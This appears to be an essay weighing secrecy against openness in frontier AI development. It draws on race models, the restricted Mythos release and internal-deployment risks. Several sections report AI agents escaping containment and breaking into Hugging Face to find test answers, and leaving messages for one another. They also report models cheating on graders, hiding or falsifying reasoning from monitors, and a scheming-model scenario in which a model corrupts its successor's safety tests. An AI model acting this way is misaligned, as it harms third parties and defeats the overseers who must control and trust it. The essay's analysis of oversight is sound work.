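The worry about sharing code and science is that secret algorithms help keep some developers ahead of others. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be close to the front when the most dangerous systems arrive. Suppose the leader then needs six months to design, build and test a way of controlling its system, and can only do this once the rest of the system works. A leader far ahead could stop for six months and keep its lead, but one with a rival a month behind would have to give it up, possibly to a less careful developer. The same problem arises if the safe version works but runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom added that a larger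 group of close competitors is more likely to include at least one that will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety. He considered a compromise in which developers publish freely while advanced AI is far off and become secretive as it gets close. This would keep most of the early benefits of openness. But a promise to share means little if the developer can withdraw it when sharing would matter most, so the compromise gives up one of the main reasons for being open.

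Computing power has become more concentrated since Bostrom wrote, so publishing an algorithm today would help fewer rivals catch up than his argument suggests. Most people could not afford to use it at full scale. But if Kaplan is right about how much recent progress came from better algorithms, those algorithms are worth protecting. Either way, Bostrom's analysis supports much less secrecy than companies practise, because it gives them a reason to hide their training methods but not their safety results or plans.

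### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about leads as a simple game. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

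A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − d. Winning is therefore worth slightly less than s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

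s(1 − e) ≥ s − d,

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

s = d/e when d is less than e,

and complete safety, s = 1, when d is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

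Neither team wants this outcome. Suppose both start at complete safety and one leads by 0.1. The leader wins and gets 1, and the follower gets 0.5. The follower can do better by lowering its safety to just under 0.9, which wins it the race. The leader then lowers its own safety slightly and wins again. They continue this way until the leader's safety is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. At that point the leader can expect only 0.2 and the follower 0.1. Both would have done better under an enforceable agreement to stay where they started.

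The formula gives the best case for a leader to keep its methods secret, because a longer lead directly increases safety. But the formula also includes enmity, e, and doubling it cancels the benefit of doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Anyone who uses the model to defend secrecy has to show that secrecy lengthens the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

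### Whether rivals should know where they stand

A developer can hide its methods, which helps it stay ahead, or its capabilities, which leaves its rivals unsure how far behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues examined the effect of hiding capabilities by comparing three situations: each team knows both teams' capabilities, as in the derivation above; each knows only its own; or neither knows even its own. They thought the third was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

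In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, a team that knows nothing chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), and a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + e), up to a limit of 1 in each case. The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, is given here for two sets of numbers.

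| What the teams know | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but a company that tests its own models cannot remain ignorant, so the realistic choice is between the lower two rows. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, so the danger comes from races in which both teams happen to be weak. If teams also know each other's capability, they take large risks when the two are close. Hiding capabilities makes the race safer in the right-hand column, where the teams are bitter rivals and skill matters a lot, but more dangerous in the left-hand column. Nobody has measured e or μ for the companies building AI, so they cannot use the model to determine which column they are in.

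Some of its assumptions also favour the leader. It assumes that every team understands the danger and fears it equally, whereas a real leader might think the danger small and use its lead to make money. It treats every gain in safety as an equal loss of speed, although some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part.

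Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' capabilities minus their safety, the chance that side 1 wins is

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 0, each side is equally likely to win, and at m = 6, a side that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In the limit as m grows, the side that is ahead always wins and the model becomes the earlier one.

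The authors found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory, and that secrecy about capabilities is safer only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, secrecy became safer once decisiveness (m) exceeded about 6. Below that, the race was safer when both sides knew each other's capabilities, because a side that knew it was far behind would not take desperate risks, and close rivals had less to gain from such risks. In an extension of the model where the loser's work could also cause a disaster, both sides took less care. This version may fit AI better than the original, since several companies already run powerful models.

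Emery-Xu and colleagues used historical cases to illustrate how information about a rival's capabilities can either prevent a race or set one off. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and American planners believed they were far behind. They built missiles as fast as they could, and by 1961 had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and several more later without setting off a race, whereas the public launch of the Sputnik satellite prompted the United States to launch its own within four months. These cases show that both effects can happen, but not which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model.

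In other models, a longer lead does not always improve safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a larger lead reduces risk when enmity between rivals is low but increases it when enmity is high. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager show that a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing some discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the dangerous ones. The leader must give up some secrecy to do this, but must also have something worth sharing.

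Secrecy could make AI safer without stopping the race between AI companies, as long as it lengthens the leader's lead and the leader spends the extra time on safety. Companies race whether or not they keep secrets, because they compete for customers and each product they release gives rivals a rough idea of what they can do. There is some evidence that a leader will spend the extra time on safety. When Anthropic postponed training its next model, a spokesperson said that it had also moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report. But one delay by one company, announced by the company itself, is weak evidence that every leader would do the same.

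If dangerous AI turns out to be easy to copy, secrecy could also limit how many people can build it. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considered a scenario in which a great many people could build unsafe human-level AI before anyone could build a safe version. This could happen if safe systems are much harder to make, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations cannot keep their software secret. The number of people able to build unsafe AI would then be a bigger problem than a race between a few companies. Bergal suggested investing heavily in information security and secrecy, but doubted that the large developers of the time could keep software from a determined and well-funded thief. Daniel Kokotajlo once leaned towards secrecy but has come to think it makes AI more dangerous.

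### Claude Mythos Preview and time for repairs

Anthropic put the argument about defenders into practice when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

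Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of model use. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public announcement.

Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details for flaws that nobody had repaired yet. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It does not reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had them in April. This is a useful way for a company to keep details secret while remaining accountable, at least for when it made a discovery.

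The first results, which Anthropic reported in May, are good evidence that defenders benefited. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

Elsewhere, repairs were much slower, so finding flaws early gave less protection. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired only 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some repairs. But it also said that the maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked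 it to slow down.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with AI, treating software flaws as the easy case for disclosure because patches are quick. A model that finds flaws by the thousand removes that advantage, since attackers with the same model could exploit the flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. The case for restricting such a model is therefore stronger than the case for hiding any single flaw, but it is not overwhelming, because public models help defenders too. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

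The head start was short, since Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months after announcing Mythos, though with added safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the level of hacking ability it calls "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially give only trusted testers access to the strongest of these abilities. A rival had therefore reached a similar position less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

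Nobody can know how many attacks Anthropic prevented by restricting Mythos instead of releasing it in April. But the partners did weeks of work with an advantage they would not have had later. That work did not require hiding the model's existence from the public. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do while restricting access to it, which also warned organisations outside the project to improve their defences.

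### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Patching software can take weeks, but replacing the cryptography that protects internet traffic takes years. Discovering a weakness is therefore more dangerous when people already rely on the broken method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them warned cryptographers while giving attackers very little.

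The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly have been better. The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and public attempts to break the candidate methods help show which ones to trust.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They told the public that the weaknesses existed but were not in the new post-quantum standards, and that the threat was not immediate. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact timing of the discoveries.

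Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions mostly favour withholding the methods. A remedy exists, but putting it in place takes time. The two companies had expected to take several years to adopt the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods in the meantime would help people skilled enough to use them but not to discover them.

The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. The companies made this point in defending their continued research, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, the US government's code-breaking and code-protecting agency, asked both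 companies to suspend that work. If adversaries are likely to find the weaknesses anyway, withholding the methods gives people time to change their systems, but does little good if they don't use it.

They could use that time only because they had been warned about the risk. Days earlier the agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports. This warning disclosed the risk while the methods stayed secret. Complete silence would have protected the methods slightly better, since attackers can learn even from a vague announcement that there is something to look for, but banks and hospitals would have had no new reason to hurry.

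Under this arrangement, the public still has to take the companies' and the government's word that the threat is not immediate, since outsiders cannot examine a weakness that nobody has described to them. The arrangement also does not protect messages that foreign intelligence services have already recorded. ProtoThema describes the fear that these services are storing encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If a bank changes its cryptography in 2027, that will not protect any messages recorded in 2026.

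## The case that secrecy makes AI more dangerous

Hiding a model keeps it away from most criminals and rivals, but it does nothing about harm that starts inside the company that built it. It also means fewer people can notice when something goes wrong. Researchers made both points in 2025, when they had to rely mostly on hypothetical cases. A real case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was using the model mainly responsible internally and did not plan to release it.

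### How a model can do harm before its release

AI companies have concentrated their safety testing on the period just before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this was too late. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the practice with crash tests for cars and trials for medical devices, which come before sale because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still in the laboratory. METR thought a better comparison was with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, because their developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the product.

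A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Withdrawing the model from customers or stopping staff from using it does not remove that risk while the company keeps the weights. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their existing weights before training anything more powerful. Restricted access can also fail without any theft. Kutuzov's *Particularly dangerous* mentions one anonymous Bloomberg source who said that unauthorised users had got into Claude Mythos Preview, though being able to send requests to a model does not give people its weights.

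Employees can misuse a model too, for ideological or practical reasons. Some may have access to a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual refusals. A safety test run after months of internal use cannot prevent misuse during those months.

A model can also act against its developer's wishes without anyone misusing it. Companies increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR was concerned that an agent with goals nobody intended might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. This could happen during training, before anyone had tested the model for release.

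None of these dangers comes from secrecy itself, since a company could in principle deal with all of them privately through better security, earlier tests and closer monitoring. METR objected to secrecy because the public bears the risk without knowing about it or agreeing to it, and cannot prepare for an ability it has not heard of. For example, if only a few insiders know that image generators can produce a convincing photograph of any scene, they can fool other people, who would be able to treat photographs with suspicion if they knew too.

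METR admitted that openness sometimes reduces security, and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection. It asked companies to disclose how they decide whether to build a more powerful model and what they do about the dangers, and to let independent experts examine those measures. A company can publish such a policy without helping a thief much. METR did not ask companies to announce every new ability immediately; researchers who find a software flaw also wait before publishing it.

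### A model that helps to build its successor

How much harm a model can do inside a company depends on who uses it and for what. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by Stix and colleagues in April 2025, uses "privileged access" for the position of the few people, or other AI systems, that can use an internal model, and "privileged application" for giving that model the company's most valuable work, above all automated AI research. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, so a company that automates their work can use its lead to get further ahead. Stix and colleagues thought some models might only ever be used inside the company for this reason.

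Their main scenario concerns a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In this scenario, a company unknowingly puts such a model to work on AI research, perhaps in place of human safety researchers. The model needs access to code, computing power and training data to do the job. If it helps to train the next model, it can pass on its own faults, and if it also helps to write the safety tests, it can make those faults harder to find. The next model is more capable, so the company gives it more of the work, and with each round people understand less of how their newest model was made.

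For this to happen, the model must have a goal that it hides, and the staff must fail to notice what it does to the code or the data. Outside scrutiny could make the second condition less likely. If a faulty model has influenced the company's own tests, the results may look fine, but an outside group with separate tests could still find the fault. This is the best reason to think that secrecy, and not just carelessness, makes the scenario more likely.

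Stix and colleagues did not claim that any of this had happened. For remedies, they looked at industries that handle dangerous things before selling them, such as makers of new chemicals and pesticides, and at laboratories that work with toxins. Rules there often require a risk assessment and limit who may handle the material. The report recommends that AI companies test for scheming before internal use, set rules on who can use a model and for what, and appoint a team and a board to oversee this. Companies would also give government agencies a system card before internal deployment. Most of these measures would let a company keep its model secret from the public, so they address unsupervised use more than secrecy.

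### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, concluding that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance someone would train one before the end of the decade.

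Kokotajlo expects the leaders of the first AGI project to hide the system for some months while they use it to build more powerful ones, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a forced shutdown. He notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off its money. An AGI project would also be easier to hide than earlier secret projects at technology companies, because the AI could do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

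As a result, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system trustworthy and checking that it is. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House, because a president who already supports the project is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. But the government would consult few outside experts, because any of them might leak information.

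The people in charge would also have motives to believe the system was safe. They would have approved the safety methods themselves, and would not want to discover that they had been taking huge risks. Kokotajlo imagines them considering a redesign that would probably let them monitor the system's high-level thoughts, but would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful. They could easily persuade themselves that it was probably not thinking anything terrible. Outsiders have biases too, but they would not have staked their reputations on the system being safe.

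The last step is a failure that nobody detects. Developers can notice and correct most faults, but some faults would lead a system to stop its developers from noticing them. If the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few of these faults. He compares it with rocketry, where SpaceX's engineers have well-understood laws of physics and decades of measurements, yet their Starship rockets kept blowing up. The engineers could fix the problem and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn.

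Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was a superhuman system that its developers wrongly believed they could trust. His probability estimates are not much help, because he defined six possible outcomes but gave percentages for seven, and the percentages add up to 95. He also feared the power that even a trustworthy system would give to the few people who controlled it.

He used to think openness was the greater danger. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He now thinks this race is happening anyway, and rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not, just as the Soviet Union found out about the American atomic bomb project.

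The claim about racing is the crux of Kokotajlo's disagreement with people who favour secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close can make a developer take more risks. If rivals are already going as fast as they can, news of a breakthrough cannot speed them up, but otherwise it might. Kokotajlo has no measurement of how hard anyone is racing, and one would be difficult to get.

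He also came to think that he had treated openness too simply, as a choice between publishing a model's weights and code and telling the public nothing. He now favours a middle course in which the public knows what the newest systems can do, scientists can study them, and terrorists cannot get the weights. He suggests that companies should:

- publish the scores of their best internal models once these reach an agreed level;
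- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use;
- publish a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough, and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission.

Kokotajlo guesses that this would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. He concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and he is less confident in these proposals than in the argument behind them. Security is the obvious problem, because it would be much harder to keep spies and criminals out of a group of 10,000 than out of the group of about 50 partners that Anthropic first gave access to Mythos.

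### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Both models were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test answers. They obtained passwords and similar credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

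Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the agent. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. The investigation found credentials matching those Hugging Face had lost, and on 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models might be responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

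OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. It described the stronger model as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would eventually get it. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A safety check tied to release would therefore never have applied to it. In the same update, OpenAI reported that it had deactivated the prototype. The following day, its staff found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

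In August OpenAI published a technical report, which revealed that there had been warning signs for two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with a task it could not complete offline tried to get around the block on internet access |
| By 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this at around that time |
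| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents got out again by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible |

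Agents had also been leaving messages for one another since May, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Secrecy probably made it take longer to find out who was responsible for the break-in. Hugging Face was investigating an attack by an unknown model, while OpenAI had records of similar behaviour going back to May that no outsider had seen. If OpenAI had published a warning then, Hugging Face would have had an obvious company to ask. Weak containment, not secrecy, let the models out, and a public description of the research model would not have fixed that. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the attack.

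OpenAI's later tests suggest that the same model can be more dangerous during internal testing than after release. When OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, their tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI measured this itself, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of its internal tests.

Stix and colleagues worried that a model might deliberately corrupt its successor, and the report also contains a much milder version of that scenario. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. On 19 July a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems, and used it to regain control of an internal service. One model's misbehaviour can therefore make another's easier, even if neither has a long-term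 plan.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew the broader lesson that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company earns its money from shared models, so he had a commercial reason to think so. But its security team used open-source models to investigate the attack, which is some evidence that openness helps defenders.

### The staff warnings of November 2026

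By November, people inside the companies were arguing about whether models like these should exist at all. According to Mills, sources said that the most advanced models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One reason they gave was that a more capable model can become better at cheating to get rewards in reinforcement learning. The other was that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the newest models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

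Some of Mills's sources thought that researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One suggestion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers saw risks in internal testing and use as well. As METR argues, keeping a model internal removes the danger that a customer will misuse it, but leaves the dangers of theft, misuse by staff and loss of control. Outside researchers also cannot test an internal model unless the company invites them.

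OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic had told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It added that its responsibility started in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that Mills's report includes no response from executives to that concern.

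Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common a view is in either company, and the most worried people may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. Some sources were outside the companies and may not have used the models. Readers cannot tell which model a source is describing, or whether the source saw the test or only heard about it. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for the public to hear from the employees directly, which would at least let people question them.

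Companies might also benefit from a reputation for having models too powerful to release. Kutuzov had raised this suspicion about earlier warnings from both companies, before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Mills's report appeared five days after that sale, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price the same morning. They may have fallen for other reasons, but there is no clear sign that the report worked as advertising, if anyone meant it that way.

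Parts of the testimony match the companies' public statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they behaved in ways their developers did not intend. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was better at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what it was doing.

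The claim that models invent false reasoning to deceive staff has less support. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI found that models had tried to fool the automated graders, but the models described these attempts openly in their written reasoning. There was little evidence that they had tried to fool people. The models that worried Mills's sources in November were presumably newer and may have behaved differently.

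### How far events bear out Kokotajlo's argument

The secret lead has the most evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily in August for coding and producing data but did not plan to release. However, Anthropic itself disclosed the model, and the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos. OpenAI's research prototype is a better example, since the public learned of it through its break-in at another company. Neither model was AGI in Kokotajlo's sense, so neither confirms his prediction that a company would deliberately hide AGI for months.

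The public does not know how many people at either company decide whether a model is trustworthy, but the Hugging Face incident suggests that very few people can end up making important decisions. Kokotajlo worried that leaders would read the warnings and dismiss them. But at OpenAI, the staff on call let the test continue in June, and the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand what the agents were doing.

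Motivated reasoning is harder to establish. After the break-in, safety experts said the models might have reached a category of risk for which OpenAI's own policy required exceptional measures (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …*). In August OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, and announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The timing invites suspicion, but rules written for hypothetical dangers may need to change when the dangers become real. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release, which it would have had little reason to do if it had convinced itself that the model was safe.

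An undetected catastrophic failure is still conjecture. OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks before the company understood what was happening, but they were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found no sign of a larger aim. Public evidence cannot settle the question, because an undetected failure would not appear in it. The absence of a known catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence against Kokotajlo, though it does not support him either.

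### The companies' replies

Companies reply that they can be careful without the public watching. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, then tests their behaviour and monitors them closely during internal deployment. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented misaligned behaviour.

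OpenAI has also stopped work when things went wrong. It paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence in completing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

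These decisions slowed OpenAI down, which counts against Kokotajlo's view that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. But they are not strong evidence of restraint, since the September pause lasted less than two weeks.

The changes to OpenAI's monitoring are more impressive. The company built Control Room, a system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. A separate model monitors each frontier model during training and can use Control Room to stop it. OpenAI says this monitor detected the September incident, whereas in July the company took more than a week to connect its own models with the break-in. It made these improvements itself, but only after a public failure, and it's hard to know whether it would have done as much if nobody outside had noticed.

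Companies can also point out that outsiders may add little unless they have deep access. After the break-in, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

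The review concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI conducted its investigation. The reviewers could therefore independently describe what the models did that week, but could not judge whether staff should have stopped them in May or June. The public learned about those missed warnings from OpenAI's own report.

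This is a good argument against relying on short visits, but it also supports giving reviewers wider access. Outsiders have found problems when they could observe the models directly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

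## How secrecy weakens public oversight

The UK's AI Security Institute could count unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because it was watching when they happened. Most public bodies never get to observe models this closely. To control a dangerous technology, a government has to notice that there is something to examine, assess how dangerous it is, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. Each step depends on the one before it, since officials can't assess a model they have never heard of.

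| Step | What officials need to know | What happens if they don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a model exists, roughly what it can do, and that the company is using it | They ask no questions |
| Assess | Test results and how staff got them, past incidents, safeguards, and what the model can reach inside the company | They rely on the company's own judgement |
| Decide | How the danger compares with the benefits, what a remedy would cost, and how soon rivals will have the same ability | They act too late, or restrict something harmless |
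| Enforce | Whether the company did what they required | The company can ignore them |

In the Hugging Face incident, officials did not know in May what OpenAI's staff knew. If they had, they could have asked whether the containment worked before the hacking tests resumed in July. The White House did know about Claude Mythos Preview, but it had no specific legal power to enforce its decision. More disclosure would not have supplied that power, so secrecy is only one of the things that can defeat oversight.

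### Why scrutiny starts at release

Scrutiny usually starts when a company releases a product. Customers complain, journalists try the product, and competitors take it apart. A consumer agency can check the claims in its advertisements, and an injured customer can sue. The release date can also serve as a deadline for whatever a law or voluntary promise requires of the company.

AI companies' promises to the Biden White House followed this pattern. The companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models that they released to the public. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) describes how loosely they treated even this commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. During those weeks, nobody outside Google knew whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities,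 but people at least knew the model existed and could ask where the results were.

Release also exposes faults that the company has missed. OpenAI's tests failed to catch that an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, but it was obvious to users. Far fewer people are able to notice a fault in an internal model, and they all work for the company.

When a company deploys a model internally without releasing it, there are no customers, advertisements or publication date to alert outsiders. Rules that apply only on release don't cover this use, and some recent statutes that do mention internal use leave gaps. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser on AI, argued that careful regulation is impossible when the public and many experts don't know what companies are building.

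There is a case for waiting until release to inspect AI models, because companies run many experiments, most of them harmless, and officials could not inspect them all. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that biosecurity rules cover laboratory research whether or not anyone plans to release what it produces. Those rules depend on what people are handling, and an AI rule could likewise depend on what a model can do or what work the company gives it.

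### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The governor of California requested the California Report on Frontier AI Policy after vetoing an AI safety bill. The report examines earlier industries, including tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies knew more about a danger than the public did.

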